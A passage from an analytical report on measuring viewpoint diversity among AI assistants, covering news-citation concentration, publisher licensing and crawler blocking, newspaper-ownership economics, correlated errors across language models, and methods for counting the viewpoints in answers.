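| Google AI Overviews | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| ChatGPT | 1.35 | 1.33 |
| Grok | 1.23 | 1.11 |

Carragher also estimated what would happen if all of Google's ordinary search traffic went through AI Overviews and readers followed their citations. The HHI of American news owners would rise by 33%, compared with 10% from the merger of Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. Carragher has no evidence yet that traffic follows citations, so this estimate is not a forecast.

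Some of the extra concentration may come from small samples. Suppose an assistant chose outlets at random in proportion to their traffic, and H is the HHI of that traffic as a fraction. After *n* citations, the expected HHI of the citations is

H + (1 − H)/n

If H is 0.2 and an auditor collects 20 citations, the expected score is 0.24. Citations would look 20% more concentrated than traffic even though the assistant favoured no publisher. With 1,000 citations the difference almost disappears. This could matter in Carragher's smallest countries, and it certainly does for some results in the AI Information Map. In the Romanian data, each of ChatGPT's six leading sources has 7.1% of its citations, or one in fourteen, so the ranking probably rests on about fourteen citations.

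### Different assistants, different outlets

Yang compared the models' news citations using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two models cite outlets in the same proportions and 0 when they share no outlets. Models from the same company scored between 0.82 and 0.99, and models from different companies scored between 0.11 and 0.58. Asking a second model from the same company therefore adds little variety in the outlets cited.

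Carragher's results seem to point the other way. When a country's outlets are ranked by how often each assistant cites them, two assistants' rankings have a median correlation of 0.65. Each assistant's ranking has a correlation of about 0.51 with traffic, so if the rankings had only popularity in common, we would expect a correlation of about 0.26 (0.51 × 0.51). But the two studies use different measures. Cosine similarity depends mainly on the largest shares, whereas a rank correlation treats every outlet alike. OpenAI's and Perplexity's models could both cite Reuters more than a county newspaper, even though Reuters gets 22.8% of the news citations from OpenAI's models and 1.5% from Perplexity's.

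In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) sent the same 11,500 queries to Google Search, AI Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash in December 2025. They measured overlap with the Jaccard similarity, the number of pages two lists share divided by the number of distinct pages across both. Two lists of nine pages each, with three pages in common, score 3/15, or 0.2.

| Comparison | All queries | Debate questions |
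|---|---|---|
| AI Overviews and Google Search | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Gemini and Google Search | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| AI Overviews and Gemini | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Some of the difference is chance, since two runs of the same query scored only 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Switching from Google Search to Bing also changed the sources more than switching to AI Overviews did. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, Google Search had an overlap of 0.14 with Bing and 0.23 with AI Overviews. The switch to AI Overviews affects far more people, though, because Google shows them by default and few people use Bing.

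Gemini also drew less on popular websites than Google Search did. The thousand most popular sites supplied about 28% of Gemini's pages, compared with 37.8% of Google Search's. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that most AI search tools cited less popular sources than Google's ordinary results did. These results are compatible with Carragher's finding, because an assistant can repeatedly cite the same few obscure sites and because Carragher counted only news outlets.

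The language of a question can matter as much as the choice of assistant. Hungarian-language newsrooms received 20.3% of citations when the Center asked in Hungarian and 3.7% when it asked the same questions in English. Carragher found that, of the citations to a country's own outlets, 16.7% went to state-controlled ones when people asked in the national language and 6.0% when they asked in English. Russia and China account for most of that difference. A regulator who tested assistants only in English would miss both effects.

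Two of the audits also rated the outlets' political leaning. Yang used data on whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared an outlet's links on Twitter, and found that 73% to 85% of each company's news citations went to centrist outlets, 15% to 26% to left-leaning ones, and at most 1.2% to right-leaning ones. Minici and colleagues used ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, and found that GPT-4o-Mini and Claude cited more right-leaning outlets than Google News did, while Gemini leaned slightly further left. The two audits differed in their baselines as well as their ratings. Yang measured distance from a fixed centre and Minici and colleagues measured distance from Google News, so an assistant can be left of the centre but right of Google News.

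### Licences and blocked crawlers

Some of these differences between assistants result from publishers' decisions. IPPR found that ChatGPT cited the Guardian in 58% of its answers and the BBC in none. The Guardian has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to keep AI companies from using its content. An OpenAI spokesperson told City AM that the company respects the BBC's choice.

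The Guardian's prominence is only limited evidence that licences affect citations. The newspaper was also Gemini's most common source, in 53% of answers, which an agreement with OpenAI cannot explain. Minici and colleagues made a better comparison, using 68 outlets with OpenAI agreements. GPT-4o-Mini ranked these outlets higher, and gave them a larger share of its results, than the other systems did. But OpenAI may have signed agreements with outlets that its search already favoured. An agreement also does not guarantee prominence. The Guardian had been a partner for three months at the time of the study but ranked lower in the models' lists than in Google News. To isolate the effect, researchers would need to compare an outlet's citations before and after it signs.

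The evidence on blocking is stronger. Grossman and colleagues found 21 large publishers, including the BBC, CNN, Reuters and the New York Times, that Gemini never cited, although Google Search and AI Overviews each returned them for at least 20 queries. All 21 block Google-Extended, a setting that lets websites keep their pages out of Gemini's training and answers. AI Overviews can still use pages from sites that block Google-Extended, but for reasons nobody has explained, they cited those sites less often than Google Search did, even after the researchers allowed for popularity and subject.

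A publisher's block on crawlers works only if the AI company honours it. IPPR found the BBC in 36% of Perplexity's answers, although Tobitt notes that the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers.

Limits on concentration are harder to apply when publishers block AI crawlers. Suppose an assistant cites four newspapers equally often, which gives an HHI of 2,500. If one blocks the crawler and the other three are still cited equally, the HHI rises to 3,333. A regulator who penalised the assistant for the higher score would be punishing it for respecting a publisher's wishes. Licensing could also affect concentration, because not every publisher gets an offer. Dragomir reports that large publishers have negotiated agreements with AI companies, while local, regional, ethnic and indigenous journalism, and journalism in languages other than English, has mostly been left out. If licences increase citations,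 they will tend to favour publishers that were already large.

### What a citation share can stand for

Treating citation shares as a measure of viewpoints assumes that the cited pages shaped the answer, which is often untrue. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, found serious sourcing problems in a third of answers. Journalists from 22 public media organisations in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. This does not mean that a third of citations were wrong, since one answer may contain many. For individual citations, Grossman and colleagues cite an earlier finding that about a quarter did not support the sentence they were attached to. Such errors hardly affect the shares if they fall on all outlets equally, but if models tend to attach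 famous outlets' names to claims from elsewhere, the leading outlets' shares will be too high.

An accurate citation may still not show who did the reporting. Suppose an answer about a flood cites ten local newspapers once each, and all ten printed the same Reuters story. The HHI is 1,000, the value for ten equal sources, even though the answer draws on only one account of the flood. If the assistant had cited Reuters directly, the HHI would have been 10,000. In Yang's data, over a third of the OpenAI models' news citations were to Reuters and the Associated Press. Their high score may therefore partly reflect a reliance on agencies that would have been hidden if the models had cited newspapers carrying the same stories. An auditor could correct for this by grouping articles with nearly identical text before counting them.

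The outlets an assistant cites are also a poor guide to the positions it presents. In the one-paper town, an assistant could present both cases while citing only the balanced paper, or argue only for closure while citing ten outlets. Grossman and colleagues found that 33.4% of AI Overviews on debate questions began with a yes or a no, which a list of links would not show. A citation does not imply endorsement either. In the Hungarian study, seven of the ten assistants advised caution about the news site Index.hu, yet it was the tenth most cited source.

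Some answers cite nothing, so they are left out of the citation shares. In the Hungarian sample, 24 of the 400 runs had no links, and 17 of those came from DeepSeek. Other answers name sources without linking to them. Mistral Vibe named 518 outlets, the widest range of any assistant, but linked only 12% of the sources it used, so an auditor who collected only links would miss most of them. These omissions matter most if they depend on the question. If an assistant searched the web for election dates but answered questions about abortion from its training, its citation score would cover only the answers about dates.

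Citation concentration is more useful as a measure of how much assistants depend on particular publishers. If Reuters receives 22.8% of a company's news citations, a mistake by Reuters could reach many answers, and Reuters would negotiate a licence from a strong position. A regulator could also use citation shares to see whether local newspapers appear in answers about their own towns. These uses don't depend on whether the outlets disagree.

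A high score is only a reason to read the answers and check which viewpoints they contain. Minici, Yang and Carragher scored the outlets but did not count the positions in the text, so their audits cannot show whether answers with more sources contain more views. An auditor could test this by scoring the outlets and counting the positions in the same answers.

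## Do more owners or more models mean more viewpoints?

Judging pluralism from a list of owners assumes that separately controlled outlets express different viewpoints. The FCC made this assumption in 2003. Terry (2012), in *The Use of Social Science Evidence by the Federal Communications Commission*, reviewed 1,039 of the commission's ownership decisions and found very little evidence for it. Economists have tested it more directly, with mixed results. For assistants, the equivalent assumption is that models from rival companies give different answers.

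### Why rivals may crowd together

In 1929 the economist Harold Hotelling imagined two sellers on a street. Each gains customers by moving towards the other, so they end up side by side in the middle. Newspapers competing for readers along a political spectrum could converge in the same way. Steiner made a related argument about broadcasting in 1952. Competitors may duplicate one another if a fraction of one large audience brings in enough revenue to cover each competitor's costs, as George (2001) explains in *What's Fit To Print*.

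Suppose 700 of a town's 1,000 newspaper readers want the high street closed to cars and 300 want it open. Each reader buys one paper, but only if it agrees with them. Two rival papers that both campaign for closure sell 350 copies each. Neither switches sides, because it would then sell only 300. Someone who owned both papers would put one on each side and sell 1,000 copies instead of 700. Readers would then have two viewpoints to choose from instead of one, even though the HHI would rise from 5,000 to 10,000.

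Adding competing papers eventually produces a second viewpoint. A third paper would sell 233 copies if it joined the campaign to close the street and 300 if it opposed closure. But if only 60 readers opposed closure, the first fifteen papers would all campaign for it. The sixteenth would be the first to sell more by opposing it, and few towns could support that many papers.

A monopolist's variety is easily lost, however. George cites Beebe's 1977 point that a monopolist will remove duplication but may have no reason to replace it with anything new. If opponents of closure would buy the paper that supports it anyway for the football results, the owner gains nothing by publishing a second paper. The owner may also care about more than sales. An owner with a car park on the high street might give up 700 readers to end the campaign for closure, and then nobody would print the case for it. Two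 rivals who agree today offer no more variety than one paper does, but either can change sides without the other's permission.

Rival papers also have a reason to differ, because similar ones have to compete harder on price and for advertisers. Theory therefore doesn't settle whether more owners bring more views.

### Evidence from newspapers

In *Competition and Ideological Diversity* (2014), Gentzkow, Shapiro and Sinkinson studied American daily newspapers in 1924, when hundreds of cities had competing papers and most papers had ties to one of the two main parties. Each Republican paper already in a town made a new paper about 15 percentage points less likely to be Republican. The economists built a model of how papers chose whether to open, which party to support and what to charge, fitted it to the 1924 data and used it to simulate other arrangements.

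| Simulated arrangement | Towns with more than one paper | Towns with papers from both parties | Households that read both parties' papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary competition | 256 | 143 | 2.9% |
| Each paper picks a party as if it had no rivals | 256 | 68 | 1.4% |
| One owner for all the papers in a town | 126 | 62 | 1.1% |
| Rivals set prices and sell advertising together, but edit separately | 415 | 238 | 3.9% |

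Competition roughly doubled the number of towns with papers from both parties. Under a single owner that gain disappeared, mostly because the owner ran fewer papers. Among single-owner towns that still had at least two papers, about half had papers from both parties, much as under competition.

In the simulation, control of the newsroom mattered more for viewpoints than control of advertising, which is a problem for anyone who measures concentration by business. In the last arrangement in the table, papers set prices together, so a regulator might treat them as one company and record a large loss of competition. But their higher profits attracted more papers, and the number of towns with both parties' papers rose by two-thirds.

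Even under ordinary competition, only 2.9% of households read papers from both parties, though about 22% lived in a town that had both.

George reached a more favourable view of mergers. The study used reporters' job titles to identify which of about 150 subjects newspapers covered in 207 American markets in 1993 and 1999. The loss of one owner was associated with 0.7 fewer newspapers in a market but about four more subjects covered, compared with an average of 33 subjects in 1993. The remaining papers in a market also became less alike. This fits Steiner's argument, since an owner with two similar papers has good reason to change one of them.

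The evidence is weaker than it looks. In the fifth of markets with the largest populations, which lost the most owners, the number of topics rose by 46%. In most of the other markets it fell, and in the rest it hardly rose. Newspapers in big cities may have hired specialists for reasons unrelated to mergers, or the directory that George used may have begun to list their jobs in more detail. When George grouped the topics into about 50 broader ones, the gain from losing an owner fell to about one topic. George also tried to isolate the effect of mergers by predicting them from a market's population, but that doesn't work if big cities were gaining specialists anyway. The study also counted topics rather than viewpoints, so it would record a gain if a merged newspaper hired a gardening correspondent, even if the town had lost an editor who opposed the mayor.

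### Do owners or readers decide what a newspaper says?

Gentzkow and Shapiro (2010), in *What Drives Media Slant?*, compared how much owners and readers influence a newspaper's slant. They found 1,000 phrases that one party in Congress used much more than the other. In 2005, for example, Republicans said "death tax" 365 times and "estate tax" 46 times, while Democrats said "death tax" 35 times and "estate tax" 195 times. They then measured whether the news pages of 429 local newspapers sounded more like Republicans or Democrats. They left out opinion articles and Associated Press stories where they could, to measure each paper's own reporting.

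The political views of local readers explained 22% of the differences in slant between newspapers in the same state. The owner's identity explained 4%, which was too small to distinguish from zero. Newspapers with the same owner resembled one another, with a correlation of 0.29, mostly because companies buy papers in similar places. Allowing for the state and for how Republican the market was reduced the correlation to 0.09. Owners' political donations did not predict slant either.

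Newspapers could instead be shaping their readers' politics. Gentzkow and Shapiro checked this by predicting local politics from church attendance, which a newspaper is unlikely to change, and still found a link between local politics and newspaper slant.

The finding weakens the premise that each owner adds a viewpoint, but it doesn't show that owners are harmless. Gentzkow and Shapiro warn that an overall measure of slant can miss an owner's influence on particular subjects. They cite evidence that newspapers covered the 1996 Telecommunications Act more favourably if their parent companies stood to gain from it. They also note that nearly every local newspaper was a monopoly, so most of the variety they measured was between towns. If every paper follows its local majority, the country has many viewpoints in print, but a conservative in a liberal town has no local paper that agrees with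 them.

### What changed when Sinclair bought a station

Comparing outlets before and after a sale gives a clearer test of owners' influence. Sinclair Broadcast Group, an American company with a reputation for conservative politics, bought a group of local television stations in September 2017. Researchers compared how the news changed at those stations and at others in the same markets, which removes the effect of events that hit the whole area, such as a hurricane. At the stations Sinclair bought, the share of news about national politics rose by about three percentage points, or a quarter of the usual level, and the share about local politics fell by about 1.5 points. The stations' language also moved to the right by about as much as a typical station differs from the average, while their audiences barely changed.

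This could have been the effect of large owners in general or of Sinclair in particular. *Media Consolidation* (Martin, Mastrorocco and colleagues, 2024) examined 216 station purchases by Sinclair and two other large groups, Nexstar and Gray. Coverage of local places and politicians fell by about 10% after Sinclair bought a station, rose by a similar amount under Nexstar, and did not change detectably under Gray. The purchase of a station would have the same effect on an HHI whichever of the three groups bought it, but the effect on the station's news would depend on the buyer.

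The studies measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to contradict Gentzkow and Shapiro's finding about owners. An owner can make a newspaper's coverage less local without changing its slant. An average across many owners can also hide a few who interfere a great deal. Audiences may also differ in how they respond to a change in slant. Gentzkow and Shapiro estimated, with wide uncertainty, that a newspaper would lose about 18% of its circulation if its slant moved one standard deviation from the most profitable position. Sinclair's viewers mostly kept watching when the company changed the politics of its news, perhaps because people also turn on local news for the weather and sport.

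George's results also differ from Sinclair's because of where the merged outlets were. When one company owns two papers in the same town, they take readers from each other, so the owner gains by making them different. When it owns stations in different towns, they do not compete, and it saves money by showing the same report on all of them. A local HHI rises in the first case, even though topics may become more varied, and stays the same in the second, even though topics may become less varied.

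Both situations can arise with assistants. A company that runs two assistants for the same public has a reason to make them different. A developer that licenses one model to many companies is closer to Sinclair, because training a model is expensive and reusing it is cheap. Assistants also lack the main source of variety that Gentzkow and Shapiro found, which was the differences between the towns that local newspapers serve. The leading assistants all compete for the same public, so their developers may all aim at the same typical user. Personalisation could restore some variety between users, but each user might then hear only what they already think, like the readers of a partisan paper.

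### Why models from rival companies may agree

*Algorithmic monoculture* means that many decision-makers rely on the same model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) and Bommasani and colleagues (2022). The usual example is hiring. If every employer screens applicants with the same software, one mistake can shut somebody out of every job. Bommasani and colleagues also proposed that models with shared components, such as training data, tend to give similar outputs. If so, a monoculture can exist even when every company trains its own model.

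Rival models could end up giving similar answers in at least three ways. The simplest is that their developers train them on many of the same web pages and books, so all of them learn little about views that are rare in those texts.

The second is post-training, which turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions. Developers often ask raters to compare answers, then train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. This can make the model's answers more one-sided than the raters' views. If 60% of raters prefer an answer in favour of closing the high street, a model trained only to maximise average approval will favour closure every time. Developers usually limit how far this training can change a model, which reduces the effect. But if rival companies give similar instructions to similar raters, their models will lose the same minority views.

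Finally, developers train models on text that other models wrote, either deliberately, because it is a cheap source of examples, or because it is now common on the web. The new model may then pick up the older models' omissions along with their skills.

In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) review research on these causes, including the Artificial Hivemind study of similar answers across models, and report that researchers have identified post-training most consistently. In their own experiment, they asked eight families of open models for solutions to climate change. They sampled each prompt 50 times and compared versions from before and after post-training, which makes it possible to see which solutions become rarer in several families at once. They also found that a model specialised in climate questions can help to preserve a broader range of solutions, so a developer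 can add something the leading models leave out without matching their general ability.

There is some evidence that post-training moves models in a common political direction. Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, combined four measures:

1. whether a model's language resembled that of Democrats or Republicans in Congress, much as Gentzkow and Shapiro had done for newspapers;
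2. whether its policy recommendations were left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning;
3. how favourably it wrote about politicians and other public figures on each side;
4. how it scored on three political questionnaires.

Nearly all the ordinary chat models, which came from several rival companies, leaned left, though by different amounts. Models that had not yet been through post-training leaned less and scored near the centre on the questionnaires. But they often answered incoherently, which would pull any score towards the middle.

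The chat models in Rozado's study, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old. Rozado also acknowledges a weakness in the language measure, which is that phrases Democrats favour, such as "health insurance", may be more common in everyday English than phrases such as "balanced budget". Two models with the same average lean can also offer different views. One might recommend a higher minimum wage and mention the case against it, while the other recommends more public housing and mentions no objections.

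The common lean is not inevitable. Rozado also tested two experimental models, one given extra training on partisan text from the left and the other on partisan text from the right, and both mostly wrote with the intended lean. Such training is fairly cheap, so a developer could shift its model's political lean as Sinclair shifted that of its stations.

### How often models make the same mistake

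Two good models will often agree because both are right. Kim and colleagues therefore measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on questions both got wrong, using results from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice tests.

| | HELM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 71 | 349 |
| Questions | 14,042 | 12,032 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 60% | 42% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 33% | 13% |

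After allowing for other features such as accuracy, models from the same company agreed more than models from different companies, but only by about two percentage points on HELM and seven on Hugging Face. Counting companies instead of models would therefore remove only a small part of the overlap. On HELM, when a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, they gave the same answer 99.9% of the time. Neither company had announced any connection between them, so a count based on ownership would have treated the two models as independent.

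More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. If that continues, the leading assistants will become more alike as they improve. Shared errors still appear in the newest research. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time.

Kim and colleagues simulated a job market to see how shared errors affect applicants. Each employer interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If twenty employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Similarly, if twenty assistants tend to leave a view out of the same answers, somebody who asks all of them may still never hear it.

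Combining models by majority vote does not help either. In the Colombian study, the majority answer of fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Yet at least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4% of questions. Voting discards an answer that only one or two models give. That is a reasonable risk when the aim is to find a single correct answer, but a service that summarised several assistants this way would remove the minority views that are the reason for asking more than one.

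### Counting models after allowing for correlation

Correlated models are worth fewer independent ones, and a formula from survey statistics estimates how many. Suppose *n* models have scores that vary equally, and every pair has correlation ρ. The average of their scores then varies by [1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n times as much as a single score. For independent models, the figure would be 1/n. The number of independent models that would give an equally steady average is therefore

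effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used the correlation between models' errors to estimate how many independent models a group of nine was equivalent to. Each model judged 1,000 items. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

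The table shows how quickly the benefit of extra models runs out.

| Correlation between models | 4 models | 20 models | Unlimited models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.50 | 4.17 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.82 | 2.33 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.18 | 1.23 | 1.25 |

With a correlation of 0.4 between models, any number of them is equivalent to at most 2.5 independent models. Four models with a correlation of 0.2 are also equivalent to 2.5 independent ones, so a regulator might gain more from adding one unusual model than from adding a dozen similar ones.

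Models also differ in popularity. If wᵢ is each model's share of use, and ρᵢⱼ is the correlation between models i and j (1 for a model with itself), the formula becomes

effective number = 1 / (Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ ρᵢⱼ)

If no two models are correlated, this equals 1/HHI. It also matches the effective number based on Rao's measure, with correlation in place of similarity.

The earlier market of five assistants ran on three models. Company P's model had 75% of use, and company S's two models had 15% and 10%. Their HHI of 0.595 gives an effective number of 1.68. If P's model has a correlation of 0.4 with each of S's, which have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the sum rises by 2 × (0.75 × 0.15 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 0.10 × 0.4 + 0.15 × 0.10 × 0.8) = 0.174, to 0.769. The effective number falls to 1.30.

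To use this for viewpoints, an auditor would need to correlate something other than right and wrong answers. One option is to list the positions on many questions and record how often each model presents each one. The correlation would still measure how much the models depend on one another, not how many views they cover. If two models both present every position every time, nothing varies and the correlation is undefined.

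Opposed voices cause the reverse problem, because two newspapers that usually take opposite sides have a negative correlation. If it is −0.5, the formula counts them as four independent papers, and as it approaches −1, the count grows without limit. Yet the two papers are hardly independent statistically, since one's position predicts the other's. The party newspapers of 1924 were hardly independent either, because new papers chose their party partly in response to those already in town. Press regulators want outlets that are free to disagree, which doesn't require their opinions to be unrelated. An auditor could avoid the absurd scores by treating negative correlations as zero, but outlets would then get no credit for contradicting each other.

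### Clear evidence or a common cause?

Models might agree because the evidence supports one answer, or because training gave them the same tendency. The difference matters to a user who asks a second assistant to check the first. Suppose each is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. If their errors are independent and they agree, the chance that they are right is 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.2²), or 94%. If the second always gives the same answer as the first, the chance is still 80%, and the user cannot tell the two cases apart from the matching answers alone.

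Kim and colleagues look only at wrong answers, which excludes agreement that comes from being right, but the remaining agreement may not all come from a link between the models. Their 33% figure for chance agreement assumes that all three wrong answers are equally tempting. If independent models that answer wrongly choose them 75%, 15% and 10% of the time, two such models will agree about 60% of the time (0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10²), which is the average Kim and colleagues found on HELM. A trick question could produce this pattern even in unrelated models. Accurate models would then agree more often when wrong, partly because trick questions make up most of what they still get wrong. If the answer key is mistaken, two models that are both right will count as sharing an error.

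Comparing the models' mistakes with students' can help explain why the models choose the same wrong answer. If students who get a question wrong mostly choose the same option as the models, the question may be misleading, or the models may have learned a common human misconception. If the students' mistakes are spread across the options but the models' are not, the cause is more likely to be specific to the models.

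Contested questions have no agreed correct answer, so an auditor has to separate the factual claims in a viewpoint from the position it takes. Whether closing a high street to traffic would reduce pollution there is a question of fact, and models' answers may agree because the measurements are clear. Whether cleaner air is worth a longer drive depends on what people value. If every model's answer favors cleaner air, the measurements alone can't explain the agreement.

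An auditor can also change one possible cause and keep the others the same. For example, the auditor could give the models new documents, such as a traffic study that finds pollution has moved to the next street. If the models' claims change to match, their earlier agreement may have come from the evidence they had. If they all repeat the old claim, a tendency learned in training is a better explanation.

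Another test is to compare versions of the same model from before and after post-training, as Peter and colleagues did. Both versions first learned from the same text, so if a view disappears from the later one, post-training caused the loss. The comparison doesn't show whether the loss is bad. Peter and colleagues point out that post-training is meant to make answers more accurate and less toxic, which should remove some of what a model would otherwise say. Every company's model should drop a false claim that closing the street is illegal but keep the argument that closure would hurt disabled drivers, and a correlation would not distinguish between losing one and losing the other.

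## Counting the viewpoints in assistants' answers

To find out whether assistants offer different viewpoints, somebody has to read their answers. Press regulators mostly avoided reading news coverage for this purpose, because reading is slow and a government body that rates views comes close to policing speech. People also disagree about how to categorize viewpoints, so a company would have had good reason to challenge any categories a regulator used to block its merger.

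Assistants remove most of the cost of counting viewpoints, because an auditor can ask the same question hundreds of times and have another model sort the answers. Wright and colleagues sorted 70 million claims this way. They used a small language model to make about 744 million comparisons, and estimate that the same work would have cost about $44,640 with GPT-5. That is a lot for a student but not for a national regulator. Universities and campaign groups can also publish such counts without raising the FCC's constitutional problem, though the problem could return if a government used the counts to penalise a company. People still disagree about which categories to use, and that choice affects the results more than any other.

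### From a question to a score

Most studies follow roughly the same steps.

1. *Choose questions.* The auditor picks questions on which people disagree, and decides how to word them.
2. *Sample answers.* The auditor decides how many answers to collect from each model.
3. *Extract claims or positions.* A person or a model reduces each answer to short statements. *More Is Not More* (2026), a study of opinions in simulated discussions, explains why this comes before any scoring. Texts differ in format, and a polite remark such as "I agree with your point" would otherwise affect the measured diversity.
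4. *Group them.* The auditor merges statements that mean the same thing, or assigns them to a list of categories prepared in advance, called a codebook.
5. *Compute a score.* This may be an effective number or the proportion of a list that the answers cover.
6. *Check the coding.* People repeat part of the extraction and grouping by hand, and the auditor compares the results.

### Counting claims

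Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims about the world in models' answers. They chose 155 topics, including free speech, the Berlin Wall and public figures from twelve countries, and inserted each into 200 templates such as "write me an essay about". They collected 1.7 million answers from 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025. Another model split the answers into claims, three sentences at a time.

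The software put two claims in the same group if each implied the other. "Closing the high street would hurt shops" and "shops would suffer if the high street closed" belong in the same group. "Closing the high street would halve shops' takings" belongs in a different one because, although it implies the first two claims, neither of them implies a loss that large. The score is the effective number of groups, calculated from entropy.

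A model with many rare claims needs a larger sample than a repetitive one before its variety shows. The researchers therefore estimated how complete each sample was. If a sample has *n* claims, and f₁ groups contain one claim and f₂ groups contain two, then

completeness = 1 − (f₁/n) × (n − 1)f₁ / [(n − 1)f₁ + 2f₂]

If a sample of 100 claims includes 20 groups of one claim and 10 groups of two, its completeness is about 0.80, so the next claim has roughly an 80% chance of belonging to a group already in the sample. The researchers discarded claims at random from the more complete samples until all the models' samples were equally complete.

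In every model family except Qwen, newer models tended to make more varied claims. GPT-5 scored highest, with the equivalent of 2,621 equally common claims per topic. The top 40 Google results scored 3,110, or 18.7% more, and the true gap is probably larger because the sample of web pages was less complete. Giving models web pages to draw on raised their scores by about 657, from an average of 940. Small models scored about 400 higher than large ones, perhaps because large models memorise more and so repeat the same material.

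These scores run into the thousands because most of the claims counted are details. An assistant could add fifty facts about the history of a high street without adding an argument for or against closing it. False claims also raise the score, and Wright and colleagues accept that diversity has to be considered alongside accuracy and relevance.

The grouping is also imperfect. An AI judge found that nearly 14% of the ungrouped claims it examined belonged in a group. Each missed match makes one claim look like two. If the software misses more matches among web pages than among models' answers, because the pages' many authors word things differently, part of the web's lead is an error. An auditor could test this by checking for missed matches in web pages and models' answers separately.

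### Asking people whether an answer represents them

Overton coverage is closer to what a pluralism regulator would want, because it starts from the positions people hold. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society treats as reasonable. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) proposed that a model could be pluralistic by presenting this whole range in its answer. *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) turned this into a measurement.

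They recruited 1,208 Americans who matched the population in age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant received three of 60 questions. For each question, participants wrote down their own view, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented that view, and voted on at least ten statements by other participants. Software then grouped people who had voted alike, and each group counted as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group gave its answer an average rating of at least 4. A model's score is the proportion of viewpoints it covered, averaged over the questions.

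One question asked whether the government should impose stricter gun control or protect broad gun rights. The software found six viewpoints. OpenAI's o4-mini covered two of them, held by about 61% and 5% of participants. It therefore scored 0.33, or 0.66 when viewpoints are weighted by their number of supporters. The other seven models covered none.

| | All viewpoints equal | Weighted by supporters |
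|---|---|---|
| Covering only one viewpoint per question (the largest, if weighted) | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Average model | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Best model, DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| All eight models' answers together | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted measure, the average model did worse than an imaginary one that satisfied only the largest group each time.

In the last row, eight answers, one from each model, cover far more viewpoints than a single answer does. Eight answers from the same model might also cover more viewpoints than one, so we would need to collect them to tell how much of the gain comes from using different models.

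The groups were often tiny. About 60 people answered each question, and the software divided them into as few as three groups (on transgender rights) and as many as nineteen (on firing government workers). On universal basic income, DeepSeek V3 covered one viewpoint out of six, with a weighted score of 0.017, which corresponds to one person in 60. If that person had rated the answer 3 instead of 4, the model's unweighted score for the question would have fallen from 0.17 to zero.

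Still, the groups were not arbitrary, since participants approved of 85% of the statements they rated from their own group and 49% of those from other groups.

The cut-off also differs from the definition, which counts a viewpoint as covered if most people who hold it feel represented. Suppose five people rate an answer 5, 5, 5, 2 and 2. Three of them feel fully represented, but the viewpoint counts as missing because the average, 3.8, is below the cut-off. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried cut-offs from 3.6 to 4 and found the same three models at the top. This supports the finding about which models score highest, but not how high the scores are.

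The choice of questions changed the ranking more. On the 15 political questions, o4-mini came first and DeepSeek V3 last. On the other 45, which covered subjects such as family, work and religion, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini next to last. A regulator interested in elections would therefore rank a different model first than one interested in everyday advice.

### Does a broad answer look biased?

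Poole-Dayan and colleagues also compared models' coverage with results from an earlier study of political slant by Westwood and colleagues, in which people judged which of two answers favoured Democrats or Republicans more. Models with higher coverage tended to seem less neutral (correlation −0.41). If this is right, a regulator who demanded neutrality could get narrower answers.

The evidence for it is weak. The correlation covers only seven models and 15 questions, and seven unrelated pairs of numbers would show a correlation at least this strong more than a third of the time. It also depends on o4-mini, which had both the highest coverage and the most slant. The correlation among the other six models is +0.08.

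*Coordinates of Capability* (2026), a paper on how to evaluate models, nevertheless cites the correlation as proof that pluralism is more than giving safe, centrist answers. The conclusion is sensible, but it already follows from the definitions. An answer that recommends closing the high street only at weekends may look neutral to both camps while presenting neither camp's case. To test whether breadth itself makes an answer look biased, researchers could have the same model write a narrow and a broad answer to each question, then ask people to rate both for slant.

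### Finding out which views are missing

A regulator can't tell from a coverage score of 0.4 which views are missing. Several studies from 2026 look for the missing views directly.

In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) used Goodreads reviews of 100 books. For each book, they sorted the sentences of 1,000 human reviews into groups with similar content, which they call aspects. A review's perspective is its mix of aspects. For example, one reader may write mostly about the characters and another mostly about the ending. They sorted each book's mixes into five groups and checked which aspects and perspectives appeared in reviews written by models.

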